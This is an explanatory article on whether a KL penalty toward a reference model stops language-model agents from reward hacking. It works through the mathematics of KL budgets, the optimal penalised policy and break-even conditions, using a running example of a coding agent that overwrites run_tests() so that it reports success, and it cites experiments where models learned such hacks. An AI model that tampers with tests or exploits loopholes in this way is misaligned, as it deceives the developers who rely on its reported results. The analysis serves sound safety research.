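# Does KL regularization toward a reference policy stop AI agents from exploiting loopholes?

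## What are a KL penalty and an agent exploit?

In reinforcement learning, a language model produces outputs, receives a numerical score for each one, and shifts towards the outputs that scored well. KL regularization subtracts a penalty from the score based on how far the model has moved from a reference model, usually the version from which training started. This movement is measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard quantity in information theory. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training models with scores learned from people's judgments, Lambert reports that most implementations as of 2026 include such a penalty.

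Researchers introduced the KL penalty to keep generated melodies and sentences from degenerating. Language models now also work as agents that edit files and run programs, and some learn to cheat on their tasks during training. Researchers disagree about whether the penalty helps prevent this cheating.

### An agent with a loophole

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For each new token, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a program draws one according to those probabilities. An agent is a language model that can write tool calls, which the surrounding software treats as commands, such as opening a file or running a program. The software carries out each command and adds the result to the text, and the model continues writing. A run, or trajectory, is the full sequence of the agent's outputs and the environment's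 responses on one task. The model's policy is the rule by which it chooses its next token or action, given the text so far.

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to repair a program that rejects 29 February as a date. The project contains a function, run_tests(), that checks the program and reports whether it passed. The agent can find and correct the faulty line, or it can replace run_tests() with a single line that reports success. During training, a script calls run_tests() at the end of each run and awards 1 point for a pass and 0 for a failure, so both approaches earn the point.

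That point is a proxy reward, the score that training maximises as an imperfect substitute for what the designers want, which here is a program that handles leap years. An exploit is a way of earning the proxy reward, or of seeming to finish the task, that defeats the task's purpose. Learning to do this in training is called reward hacking. Overwriting the test function is one exploit. *Steering Away From Shortcuts*, a UC San Diego thesis on coding agents, describes a related but milder behaviour, in which the agent writes the expected answers to particular tests directly into the program.

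*Steering RL Training* (2025) describes an experiment with nearly the same setup. The researchers rewarded Qwen3-4B, a small language model, for solving programming puzzles and left it able to overwrite a function that was also named run_tests(). In every run they observed, the model began to hack the reward within about 80 to 100 training steps.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) formally defines the problem. It calls a proxy reward and a true reward hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Suppose one policy corrects the date fault in 80% of runs and in the rest fails without tampering with the tests, while another always overwrites run_tests(). The proxy gives them 0.8 and 1, and the true reward gives them 0.8 and 0. The paper proves that, over the set of all policies, including those that choose at random, every pair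 of rewards is hackable unless one is constant or the two rank all policies alike. We therefore can't expect a perfect proxy in most tasks. The paper leaves open whether a hackable proxy can be safe under limited optimisation, and a KL penalty is one way to limit it.

### Measuring drift

The reference policy, written ρ here, is a frozen model from which developers measure drift. Usually it is the pretrained model, which has only learned to predict text, or a supervised version that has also learned to imitate example answers. The trained policy, π, starts as a copy of the reference and changes. The KL divergence between them is the average, over outputs y sampled from the trained policy, of the logarithm of the trained policy's probability divided by the reference's:

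KL(π, ρ) = Σ π(y) · ln( π(y) / ρ(y) )

The KL divergence is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. It is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms. If a policy always does something that the reference does in only one of 22,026 runs, and otherwise writes as the reference would, its KL divergence from the reference is about 10 nats, because the natural logarithm of 22,026 is about 10.

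A calculation by hand shows what drives the number. Let the coding agent be at a point where only three next tokens are possible, each opening a different course of action, and let training have raised the third from 1% to 25%. (The probabilities are invented.)

| The token opens | Reference ρ | Trained π | ln(π/ρ) | π · ln(π/ρ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a correction of the date code | 0.70 | 0.50 | −0.34 | −0.17 |
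| a look at another file | 0.29 | 0.25 | −0.15 | −0.04 |
| a rewrite of run_tests() | 0.01 | 0.25 | 3.22 | 0.80 |
| Sum | 1.00 | 1.00 | | 0.60 |

The divergence is about 0.60 nats. The rewrite alone contributes more than that, and the other two rows are slightly negative because the trained policy now chooses those tokens less often than the reference does.

The order of the two policies matters, which is one reason why KL divergence is not a true distance. Averaging over the reference's outputs instead gives 0.25 nats for the same table. If the reference gives the rewrite a probability of 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 100, with the difference going to the first token, KL(π, ρ) rises from 0.60 to 1.74 nats, while the divergence in the other order rises only from 0.25 to 0.29. The training penalty uses KL(π, ρ), so it is large when the trained policy often produces something that the reference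 would almost never produce. Lambert gives this as the intuitive meaning of the direction. The penalty would be infinite if the trained policy could produce an output that the reference could never produce.

The same asymmetry makes the KL penalty for dropping a habit small. The reference in the table looks at another file in 29% of cases. If the agent never did so, and corrected the date code 99% of the time instead, KL(π, ρ) would be only 0.34 nats. For exploits, this means the penalty is large for a bizarre new action but small when an agent stops double-checking its work.

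### The penalised objective

With a KL penalty, training maximises

expected reward − β · KL(π, ρ)

where β (beta) is a coefficient that the developers choose. A large β ties the model closely to the reference, and a β of zero removes the tie. Computing the KL exactly would mean summing over every possible answer, so in practice the training program samples an answer from the model, looks up the probability that each of the two policies gives to the sampled tokens, and subtracts β · ln(π/ρ) from that answer's reward.

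In the running example, the rewrite token has a log ratio of 3.22. With β at 0.1, the penalty on that token is 0.32. The run earns 1 point from the compromised test function, so it still nets 0.68. With β at 0.5, the penalty would be 1.61 and the run would net −0.61. The outcome depends on the reward at stake, the coefficient β, and how improbable the exploit is under the reference policy. The penalty accumulates over all the tokens the agent writes, whereas the reward in this example arrives once, at the end.

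A KL penalty discourages a model from moving away from a fixed reference policy, whereas Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, and related algorithms restrict how far the model may move in a single update. They do this because the data behind an update are informative only about policies close to the one that produced them. Each update is measured against the model's latest version, so the model can travel any distance from its starting point in small steps. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) trained language models with PPO and no explicit KL penalty, and the KL divergence from the initial policy grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. They also note that well-tuned PPO makes this divergence grow much more slowly than it otherwise would. Training with a KL penalty can allow similar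 drift, because developers sometimes use an earlier checkpoint from reinforcement learning as the reference. A model trained in several stages, each with a new reference, can move a little further in every one.

### What the penalty was for

The idea of rewarding an agent for staying near a prior policy comes from control theory and is older than language models. Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) applied it to pretrained sequence models in *Sequence Tutor*. They had a neural network that predicted the next note of a melody, and its tunes wandered. Rules of music theory could serve as a reward, but nobody believed that the rules captured everything that makes a tune good. So the researchers kept a frozen copy of the network, trained a second copy with the rules as a reward, and penalised its KL divergence from the frozen one. Listeners rated the second copy's melodies as significantly more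 pleasing than the original network's. A parallel experiment on generating drug-like molecules also gave a higher share of valid ones.

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, extended the penalty to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. People compared pieces of text, a reward model learned to predict their choices, and GPT-2 was then trained to raise the reward model's score. For 24-token continuations of a story, the researchers adjusted β during training to reach a KL divergence of 10 nats for cheerful text and 6 nats for vivid description, or about 0.4 and 0.25 nats per token. They used the penalty to encourage variety, to stop the policy from moving too far from the range in which the reward model is valid, and to keep the text coherent and on topic, since the human judges rated only style.

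*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) used the same formula for summaries of Reddit posts, with a supervised summariser as the reference. It repeated the first two reasons, the second of which is to guard against exploiting the reward model, so the penalty had some connection with cheating from the start. But the cheating people had in mind looked like bad writing. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), which compares AI feedback with human feedback, still uses "reward hacking" to mean highly rewarded language that is low-quality or unnatural.

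A learned reward model tends to go wrong on text unlike its training data. Such text is usually improbable under the reference policy too, so distance from the reference is a fair warning sign. The function run_tests() gives the wrong result after one specific action, an edit to one file. That edit may not be far from the reference in KL terms, because the distance depends on how often the reference would make it.

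### Two intuitions about how much the penalty does

People who discuss AI safety online have two opposing intuitions about the KL term. The hopeful one starts from a thought experiment about a device that brings about whatever outcome its owner describes. Asked to get the owner's mother out of a burning building, it does so by blowing up the building. Game-playing programs of the 2010s often found solutions like this, and language models seem to do so less. One possible explanation is that modern training changes the probabilities of actions only a little at a time. A model that has already learned to carry people out through the front door will then not start using explosives unless something similar has already been rewarded. A KL penalty against a pretrained model would strengthen this effect by keeping behaviour close to a distribution already known to be reasonably safe. Some compare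 it to quantilization, a proposal in which an agent picks at random from the better actions in a trusted range instead of searching for the single best one.

The sceptical intuition is that the KL penalty constrains sentences but does little to restrain long-term plans. It would prevent gibberish and, at a high enough setting, force the model to write natural-sounding English, but the agent would still write several well-formed paragraphs that lead naturally to overwriting the tests.

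Some early evidence suggests that a KL penalty does not always stop exploits. When Ziegler and colleagues trained GPT-2 to summarise with the penalty in place, the models became what they called "smart copiers". Sentences copied whole from the source made up 71% of the output on Reddit posts and 98% on news articles. The hired judges preferred these summaries to human-written ones, in 84% of cases for the news articles, possibly because checking for copying is a quick way to judge accuracy. The researchers also considered a more innocent explanation, that copying is the easiest way to be accurate. Either way, the penalty did not stop the models from finding a fluent strategy that their designers did not want.

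Gao and colleagues measured the penalty's effect more directly. They used a large reward model in place of human judgment and trained policies against smaller, less accurate copies of it. The large model's score first rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. Adding a KL penalty had an effect like stopping training early, and it did not improve the large model's score at a given divergence. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. The policies wrote single answers without tools. They also observe that very small, well-targeted changes could alter a policy's behaviour substantially while keeping the KL divergence small.

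A well-written plan to exploit a loophole still incurs a KL penalty. An agent can overwrite run_tests() only by writing the tokens of a tool call, and the penalty applies to those tokens as it does to any others. A long justification beforehand can make the call a likely next step under the reference policy, so that the call itself adds little penalty, but the justification is then penalized unless the reference might plausibly have written it. The disagreement is about how large the total penalty along the whole route to the exploit is compared with the reward at the end.

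One question is whether a limit that looks tight on each token still restrains an agent that writes many thousands of tokens in a run. Another is whether staying near the reference policy is safe, since it learned from human writing that includes accounts and examples of cheating.

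## How far can an agent stray over a long run if each token stays close to the reference?

The KL divergence of a whole run is the sum of the divergences at its tokens, averaged over the trained agent's runs. A hard cap on that sum, called a KL budget, limits how often the agent can do something that the reference model rarely does. A cap on the average per token doesn't limit this over a long run, because the total it allows grows with the number of tokens.

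### From tokens to runs

Let aₜ be the t-th token that the coding agent writes in a run, hₜ all the text before it, and oₜ whatever the environment adds after it, such as the contents of a file. Usually oₜ is empty, since the environment replies only to a finished tool call. The probability of a run under the trained policy π is then a product over its tokens:

P(run) = Π π(aₜ | hₜ) · E(oₜ | hₜ, aₜ)

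Here E is the probability of the environment's reply. The probability under the reference, Q(run), has ρ in place of π and exactly the same E, because a file has the same contents whichever model opens it. Dividing one product by the other therefore removes the environment, and taking the logarithm turns what remains into a sum:

ln( P(run) / Q(run) ) = Σ ln( π(aₜ | hₜ) / ρ(aₜ | hₜ) )

Now average both sides over the trained agent's runs. The left side becomes the KL divergence between two distributions over whole runs. On the right, each term becomes the KL divergence between the two models' choices of the next token:

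KL(P, Q) = average over the trained agent's runs of Σ KL( π(· | hₜ), ρ(· | hₜ) )

This is the chain rule. In the earlier example, the two models diverged by 0.60 nats at the first token, which began a rewrite of the tests in 25% of runs. If they also diverge by 0.4 nats at one later token, but only in those runs, the total is 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.70 nats.

Lang, Calandriello and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, prove the rule for a language model that exchanges turns with an unpredictable environment, including through tool use. Control theorists already knew about the cancellation, which *Guided Policy Search as Approximate Mirror Descent* (2016) derives for simple physical systems. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) explains that training programs rely on the rule when they estimate the KL of a whole text from its token-level log ratios.

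Averaging can hide large departures in rare situations. Suppose the agent behaves exactly like the reference unless a certain error message appears, which happens in one run in 1,000, and then departs from it by 9.2 nats. The total KL divergence is only 0.0092 nats. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) uses a stricter measure that takes the worst case over every possible response from the environment, which for this agent is the full 9.2 nats.

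### What a total budget allows

Let A be any event that a run either includes or doesn't, such as "the agent overwrites run_tests()". Call its probability p under the trained policy and q under the reference. Sorting the runs into those with the event and those without it splits the total divergence into four parts:

KL(P, Q) = p · ln(p/q) + (1 − p) · ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) + p · KL(among runs with A) + (1 − p) · KL(among runs without A)

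The last two parts are KL divergences with positive weights, so they can't be negative. Leaving them out gives a limit:

p · ln(p/q) + (1 − p) · ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ≤ KL(P, Q)

This follows from the data-processing inequality, which says that summarising data, here as a yes or a no, never increases the KL divergence between two distributions. *Learning Multi-Agent Orchestration* (2026) states the result for any event and notes that the left side never falls as p rises above q. Each budget therefore sets a maximum p, which the table gives for three values of q.

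| Total KL budget (nats) | Event has q = 1 in 100 | Event has q = 1 in 10,000 | Event has q = 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8% | 2.3% | 0.7% |
| 1 | 36% | 16% | 6% |
| 3 | 77% | 40% | 17% |
| 5 | 100% | 62% | 27% |
| 9.21 | 100% | 100% | 48% |
| 20 | 100% | 100% | 97% |

The middle column reaches certainty at 9.21 nats because that is the natural logarithm of 10,000. If the environment's replies are predictable, some policy reaches each of these ceilings exactly by producing the reference's own exploit runs more often and changing nothing else. An exploit that also depends on a lucky reply from the environment takes more KL, since the agent can't change the odds of that reply.

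Much of the theory of policy updates uses a cruder limit, Pinsker's inequality, which caps the difference p − q at the square root of half the KL. With a KL of 0.1 nats and q at 1 in 10,000, it allows the exploit in up to 22% of runs, while the event bound allows at most 2.3%. From 2 nats upwards, Pinsker's inequality no longer limits p. The event bound is tighter because it takes into account how rare the event is under the reference policy.

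The bound holds for every event at once, including exploits that nobody has thought of, but q has to be the probability of the whole event. Suppose a thousand different exploits each occur in 1 in 10,000 of the reference's runs, never two in the same run. The event "the agent uses some exploit" then has a q of 1 in 10. A budget of 0.1 nats allows it in up to 26% of runs, and 2.3 nats is enough to allow it in every run. A developer who works out a budget for only one named exploit therefore greatly underestimates the risk that the agent will use some exploit.

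The bound also applies to behaviour that the designers want. *Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses it to study models that train on their own best answers to maths problems. If a correct solution turns up only once in N attempts, raising its probability to η takes roughly η · ln N nats of KL divergence, less a small correction. Raising a one-in-10,000 behaviour to a probability of a half takes about 3.9 nats, whether that behaviour is a clever proof or an overwritten test. Wanted and unwanted behaviour can be hard to tell apart in practice. When human experts rechecked answers that the automatic checker had passed, they found 28% wrong on problems where a pass had taken two attempts, and 49% wrong where it had taken five to eight.

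### The effect of length

If a trained agent's KL divergence from its reference averages 0.001 nats per token, the total is 0.1 nats over a 100-token answer, which is a tight limit, but 20 nats over a 20,000-token run. A total of 20 nats is enough for the agent to do something in every run that the reference does in only about 2 of every billion runs (e⁻²⁰ ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁹).

The same exploit also adds much less KL per token in a long run than in a short one. If the reference overwrites the tests in 1 in 10,000 runs, an agent needs 9.21 nats of KL to do so every time. That averages 0.092 nats per token in a 100-token answer, which a developer might notice. In the 20,000-token run it averages 0.00046, which is 200 times smaller, even though the agent overwrites the tests every time in both cases. The KL levels that worked for short texts therefore give little guidance here. Ziegler and colleagues'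 budget for vivid description, 6 nats over 24 tokens, would come to 5,000 nats at the same rate over 20,000 tokens.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that some systems divide the KL by the length of the sequence. An agent can then lower the penalty for an exploit by reading a few more files and commenting on them as the reference would, because the extra tokens add nothing to the total KL but reduce the average. The guide recommends normalisation as one way to keep words that are split into more tokens from incurring a higher total penalty. The chain rule suggests that this worry is partly misplaced, because for a given pair of distributions over text, the total KL is the same wherever the token boundaries fall, and only the per-token average changes.

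A cap on every token is stricter than a cap on the average. If the KL divergence from the reference can't exceed 0.001 nats at any token in any context, a token that the reference picks 0.01% of the time can rise only to about 0.08%, so the agent can rarely jump straight to an exploit that depends on such a token. The divergence still adds up over a run, and with a cap of δ on each token, the limit on the total is δ multiplied by the number of tokens. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2025) and *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) calculate this total for a different pair of models, the one that generated the training data and the one being trained. An agent could still reach the exploit in many small steps if a run can drift towards it gradually.

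Keeping the total fixed therefore requires a smaller per-token cap for longer runs. A 1-nat limit on a 20,000-token run allows only 0.00005 nats per token. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) limits how far a language model may depart from a second model, in order to reduce the risk of copyright infringement. It finds an equal share for each token too conservative, because the two models already agree at most positions. Its method carries the unused allowance forward to later tokens and still guarantees that the total stays within the limit. That is sensible for copyright, but for exploits it means that a long stretch of ordinary work can build up the allowance for one large departure.

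### Where in the run the cost falls

An exploit's KL cost usually falls on a handful of tokens. To see why, take the cheapest policy that always ends up overwriting the tests. It writes as the reference does in those rare runs where the reference overwrites them. Before each token, the reference has some probability, given the text so far, of going on to the exploit. Bayes' rule shows that the log ratio of each token is the logarithm of the factor by which that token raises this probability:

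ln( π(aₜ | hₜ) / ρ(aₜ | hₜ) ) = ln( probability of the exploit after the token / probability before it )

Along the run, each "after" cancels against the next "before", as long as the environment's replies are predictable. What remains is the logarithm of 1 divided by the starting probability, or 9.21 nats for our exploit. Here is one way the sum might come about, with invented probabilities:

| Stretch of the run | Tokens | Reference's probability of the exploit, before → after | Nats |
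|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the task and the date code | 6,000 | 0.0001 → 0.0001 | 0 |
| Opens the file that contains run_tests() | 10 | 0.0001 → 0.001 | 2.30 |
| Writes that the quickest fix is to make run_tests() report success | 20 | 0.001 → 0.5 | 6.21 |
| Begins a command to edit the function | 20 | 0.5 → 0.95 | 0.64 |
| Writes the one-line replacement | 50 | 0.95 → 1 | 0.05 |
| Runs the tests, tidies up and reports | 13,900 | 1 → 1 | 0 |
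| Sum | 20,000 | | 9.21 |

The edit itself adds less than a nat of KL divergence because the agent has already written that it will make the edit, and a model trained to continue text plausibly tends to follow a stated plan. Most of the divergence now comes from the sentence that announces the plan. A longer or more gradual justification would spread the divergence over more words, but the total would still be at least 9.21 nats.

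The 13,900 tokens after the edit add no KL, because once the test function has been changed, the reference would continue in the same way. The total KL therefore doesn't grow with the length of the run, while the total allowed by a per-token limit does. When Cohen and colleagues gave an agent fixed KL budgets in an experiment, it used most of its KL at the start and little afterwards. They advise developers to think in terms of total KL.

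Measurements on real models fit this picture, although most concern ordinary skills. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), from a team at Alibaba, compared Qwen2.5-32B with two versions of it that others had trained by reinforcement learning on maths. The trained model's next-token probabilities were almost the same as the original's at more than 83% of token positions in one version and 98% in the other. The team then had the original model answer competition problems, swapping in the second version's choice only where the two disagreed strongly. Swapping about 38 tokens per answer, under 4% of the text, raised accuracy from 8% to over 25%, matching the second version. The first version was trained without a KL penalty, so the sparseness of its changes didn't come from one. The team measured the differences with a bounded relative of KL divergence, so these figures can't be converted into nats.

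The changed tokens tend to be the ones that set the direction of the text that follows. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) finds that reinforcement learning on maths mostly shifts words such as "But" and "So". *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) finds that training a model to refuse harmful requests mainly changes the first few tokens of its response. The opening words of a refusal make the rest of it likely, just as the announced plan does in the table. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trained a model to assess a request and state a decision before answering. That model's KL divergence from an unaligned version peaked near the decision, then faded as the two models converged.

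*The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (2026) describes reasoning as a series of attempts, each followed by a one-token decision to stop or try again. An attempt adds one term to the KL sum for every token in it, while the decision adds only one. An agent can therefore learn to stop checking its work by changing its policy at very few tokens, which is another reason the penalty for dropping a habit is small.

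In one experiment, a model cheated in just such a short stretch of text despite a KL penalty. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Peek at the Answer*, had no answer key, so they rewarded the model whenever its final answer agreed with the majority of its own attempts at the same problem. Accuracy first rose and then fell sharply, and the model eventually gave the same final answer to whole batches of different questions. The researchers argue that a token-level penalty encourages this because changing the answer adds penalty terms at only a few positions, while changing the reasoning adds them throughout.

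That argument counts positions but ignores how large the penalty is at each one. An answer that contradicts the reasoning before it may be extremely improbable under the reference, which makes the KL on those few tokens large in nats. But the KL coefficient in that experiment was 0.005, so even an answer with a one-in-a-million probability under the reference would lose less than 0.07 points, compared with a reward of 1 for agreeing with the majority.

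### How rare is rare enough?

A KL budget limits habitual use of an exploit far better than occasional use. Raising our exploit from 1 run in 10,000 to 1 in 100 takes only 0.036 nats, because KL is averaged over the trained agent's runs and rare behavior adds little to the average. With a budget of 1 nat, the bound keeps an exploit below half of all runs if the reference uses it in fewer than 3.5% of them. Keeping it below 10% requires a reference probability under 1 in 570,000. Keeping it below 1% requires about 1 in 10⁴⁶, which no one could check by sampling. A 1-nat budget is therefore weak protection against an action that would do serious damage even once, unless the action is close to impossible for the reference.

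The budget also has to cover all the runs that the developers care about, because the divergences of independent runs add up. A divergence of 0.1 nats per run becomes 10 nats over a hundred runs. An agent that overwrites the tests in 2.3% of runs, which 0.1 nats per run allows, has about a 90% chance of doing so at least once in a hundred runs, compared with 1% for the reference.

Under those conditions, a cap on total KL guarantees a limit on the probability of events that are rare enough under the reference, whatever strategy the agent finds. A cap on the average KL per token, with no cap on length, guarantees no such limit, because the total KL it allows reaches log(1/q) once the run is long enough, however low the rate. For the exploit with q = 1/10,000, at 0.001 nats per token, that takes 9,210 tokens.

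## Which exploits does the best penalised policy still use?

A KL budget limits how far the policy can drift from the reference model, but a KL penalty only subtracts reward for drifting, so under a penalty the amount of cheating depends on how much reward it earns. Suppose an exploit raises the reward by G, and the reference model uses it in a fraction q of its runs. The best policy under the penalty uses the exploit regularly once G exceeds β · ln(1/q). If an honest solution earns the same reward as the exploit, the best policy uses the two in the same ratio as the reference model does. Both results follow from an exact formula for the policy that maximises the penalised objective.

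### The best policy for a single response

Let r(y) be the reward for a response y. The policy that maximises expected reward − β · KL(π, ρ) is

π*(y) = ρ(y) · exp( r(y)/β ) / Z

Here Z is the sum of ρ(y) · exp( r(y)/β ) over all possible responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why no other policy does better, solve the formula for the reward, which gives r(y) = β · ln( π*(y)/ρ(y) ) + β · ln Z, and put this into the objective. The reference cancels:

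expected reward − β · KL(π, ρ) = β · ln Z − β · KL(π, π*)

The first term on the right is the same for every policy. The second term lowers the total unless π equals π*, because KL divergence is positive whenever two policies differ.

This proof comes from *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026). Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, derives the same formula with Lagrange multipliers and notes that it holds whether the reward is an automatic correctness check or is learned from human preferences. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the formula to work in control theory by Kappen in 2005 and Todorov in 2007, which researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered.

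The formula multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor that depends only on the reward. With β at 0.1, each additional point of reward multiplies the probability by e¹⁰, or about 22,026, before the division by Z. Fan cautions that practical algorithms only approximate the objective, so a real training run can produce a different policy, as some experiments with coding models did.

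### An exploit that competes with an honest solution

Dividing the formula for one response, a, by the formula for another, b, removes Z:

π*(a) / π*(b) = ρ(a)/ρ(b) · exp( (r(a) − r(b))/β )

He, Ye and colleagues (2025) state this ratio for image-generating models in *GARDO*. When the two rewards are equal, the exponential is 1, so the ratio is the same as the reference policy's.

Take the agent that has to repair the leap-year fault and earns 1 point if run_tests() reports a pass. Suppose the reference repairs the code in 5% of runs and overwrites the tests in 0.1%. (These rates are invented; measured ones for real models come later.) With β at 0.1, the best policy looks like this:

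| What happens in the run | Reference | Reward | Reference × exp(reward/β) | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent repairs the date code | 5% | 1 | 1,101.3 | 97.96% |
| The agent overwrites run_tests() | 0.1% | 1 | 22.0 | 1.96% |
| Neither | 94.9% | 0 | 0.9 | 0.08% |

Cheating becomes about 20 times more common than in the reference, but so do honest repairs, so there are still 50 repairs for every overwritten test. Lowering β doesn't change this much. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that as β approaches zero, the best policy concentrates on the highest-reward responses that the reference can produce. Here those responses include both the repairs and the cheats, so cheating levels off at 1 run in 51.

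He et al. regard the preserved ratio as a defect. If two images score equally well and the reference almost never produces one of them, the trained model will almost never produce it either. For a coding agent, the same property protects against cheating, provided that the reference solves the task honestly much more often than it cheats. If four out of five of the reference's passing runs were cheats, the best policy would also cheat in four out of five of its passing runs, because honest and cheating runs would get the same reward.

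A small difference in reward can undo the KL penalty's protection. Suppose the reward is the share of tests passed, and on a harder project an honest repair passes 60% of them, while overwriting run_tests() makes it report 100%. At a β of 0.1, the extra 0.4 in reward multiplies the odds of cheating over repairing by e⁴, or about 55. If the reference policy produces 50 repairs per cheat, the best penalised policy then cheats slightly more often than it repairs.

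### Tasks with no honest solution

Now suppose that no program can pass, perhaps because the tests depend on a missing file. The reference policy still overwrites run_tests() in 0.1% of runs and earns nothing in the rest. At a β of 0.1, the weight for cheating is again 22.0, but all other runs have a combined weight of only about 1, so the best penalised policy cheats in 96% of runs.

| β | Solvable task: repairs | Solvable task: cheats | Impossible task: cheats |
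|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 98% | 2.0% | 96% |
| 0.2 | 87% | 1.7% | 13% |
| 1 | 12% | 0.25% | 0.3% |

Between these extremes, the cheating rate depends on how often the reference solves the task honestly. With β at 0.1 and the same 0.1% rate of cheating in the reference, the best policy cheats in 17% of runs if the reference solves the task once in 200 attempts, and in 65% if it solves the task once in 2,000.

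A few impossible tasks can therefore account for most of the cheating in a training set. If one task in ten is impossible and the others are like the solvable one, the best policy at a β of 0.1 cheats in 11% of all runs, and more than four-fifths of the cheating runs are attempts at the impossible tasks. Finding and removing broken tasks would prevent more cheating here than a moderately larger penalty. The formula treats every prompt separately, but a real network uses the same weights for all of them. Cheating learned on broken tasks may therefore spread to tasks the network could have solved.

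### The break-even rule

Always using an exploit takes at least ln(1/q) nats, so the exploit pays if its gain in reward exceeds the penalty on that divergence:

G > β · ln(1/q)

For a gain of 1 point, the exploit is worth using if the reference uses it in more than 1 run in 22,026 at a β of 0.1, 1 in 148 at a β of 0.2, and 1 in 2.7 at a β of 1. Cheating increases gradually around this threshold. On the impossible task, the best policy cheats in about half of its runs when the reference's exploit rate is at the threshold, in 9% when that rate is ten times lower, and in 91% when it is ten times higher.

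The rule doesn't depend on the length of the run unless the training program divides the KL by the number of tokens, which has the same effect as dividing β by that number. In a run of 20,000 tokens, a nominal β of 0.1 then acts like a β of 0.000005. The break-even probability falls to e⁻²⁰⁰,⁰⁰⁰, so any exploit that the reference could conceivably produce is worth using.

Replacing the reference during training also weakens the penalty on exploits. He et al. do this periodically so that an outdated reference doesn't hold back their image model. If each round of training reaches its optimum and the next round uses the result as its reference, the exponential factors multiply, so n rounds at a given β have the same effect as one round at β/n. On the impossible task with β at 1, the cheating rate is 0.3% after the first round and 96% after the tenth.

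Developers could raise β until the penalty outweighs the reward from any plausible exploit, but the same penalty applies to honest solutions. Keeping cheating on the impossible task below 1% requires a β of about 0.43. At that setting, the best policy repairs the solvable program in only 34% of runs, compared with 98% at a β of 0.1.

He and colleagues avoid this trade-off by applying the penalty selectively. They compare the training score with the scores of two other reward models, and penalise only the roughly 10% of images that rank suspiciously high on the training score. They report that this prevented reward hacking in their experiments. A coding equivalent might use a second set of tests that the agent can't edit, although developers who have such tests could also put them directly into the reward.

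### When the environment's replies are random

The formula for π* assumes that the policy can give any probability to any complete response, which no policy can do when part of the run is up to chance. The best policy then follows from a recursion that starts at the end of the run and works backwards. For an action a after the text h, it is

π*(a | h) = ρ(a | h) · exp( Q(h, a)/β ) / Z(h)

Q(h, a), the value of taking action a in situation h, is the average value of the next situation over the environment's possible replies. The value of a situation is V(h) = β · ln Z(h), except at the end of the run, when it is the reward. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives this step-by-step form for agents that work through long tasks.

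Suppose that on the impossible task the system randomly refuses half of all requests to edit run_tests(), and a refusal ends the run. The reference still tries the edit in 0.1% of runs. The one-response formula, applied to whole runs, would predict successful cheating in 92% of them, which is impossible because half of all attempts fail. In the recursion, an attempt has a value of 0.5 instead of 1, so its weight is 0.001 × e⁵, or 0.148, and the best policy attempts the edit in 13% of runs and succeeds in about 6%. Halving an exploit's reliability thus reduces attempts as much as doubling β does. If the agent can try again after a refusal, the reduction is smaller, because the reference may be likely to retry after a first attempt, in which case a few more attempts add little KL.

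### Rewards without an upper limit

In all these examples the exploit earns at most 1 point. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study what a KL penalty does when some outputs can earn enormous scores. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true utility and X is an error, and they distinguish heavy-tailed errors from light-tailed ones. An error is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x, as it does for a power law. Otherwise it is light-tailed, as a normal distribution is.

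A KL penalty can be too weak to deter an exploit that is rare under the reference policy but earns a very high reward. Suppose the reference policy earns a reward of 1,000 by accident in 1 run in 10,000 and otherwise earns nothing. A policy that does this in 1 run in 100 has a mean reward 9.9 higher, but its KL divergence from the reference is only 0.036 nats. At a β of 0.1, the penalty is 0.0036 points. β would have to exceed about 270 for the penalty to outweigh the gain.

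Now suppose that rewards of 1,000,000 also occur in 1 run in 100 million. Raising their probability to 1 in 100,000 again adds about 10 to the mean reward, but increases KL by only 0.00006 nats. These rewards are 10,000 times rarer than the first ones, yet exploiting them takes about 600 times less KL, because KL grows with the logarithm of the rarity while the mean reward grows in proportion to the reward's size.

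The paper's first theorem generalizes this pattern. For any heavy-tailed reference distribution, some other distribution has a mean as high as you like and a KL divergence from the reference as close to zero as you like. The proof raises the probability of exceeding a high threshold t to c/t, for some constant c, which adds at least about c to the mean. The KL divergence is then roughly (c/t) log(1/p), where p is the original probability of exceeding t. In a heavy tail, log(1/p) grows more slowly than t, so the KL divergence shrinks to zero as t rises.

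The second theorem covers light tails, where a limit on the KL divergence does limit the mean, and the gain vanishes as the KL divergence goes to zero. The third extends the first to a language model that writes token by token, as long as the environment is predictable and the reward depends only on the finished text. Together, the theorems imply that if the true utility is light-tailed and the error makes the proxy heavy-tailed, some policies earn an arbitrarily high proxy reward while staying almost identical to the reference, and their true utility is no better than the reference's. The penalised objective then has no maximum at any β, because the sum Z is infinite.

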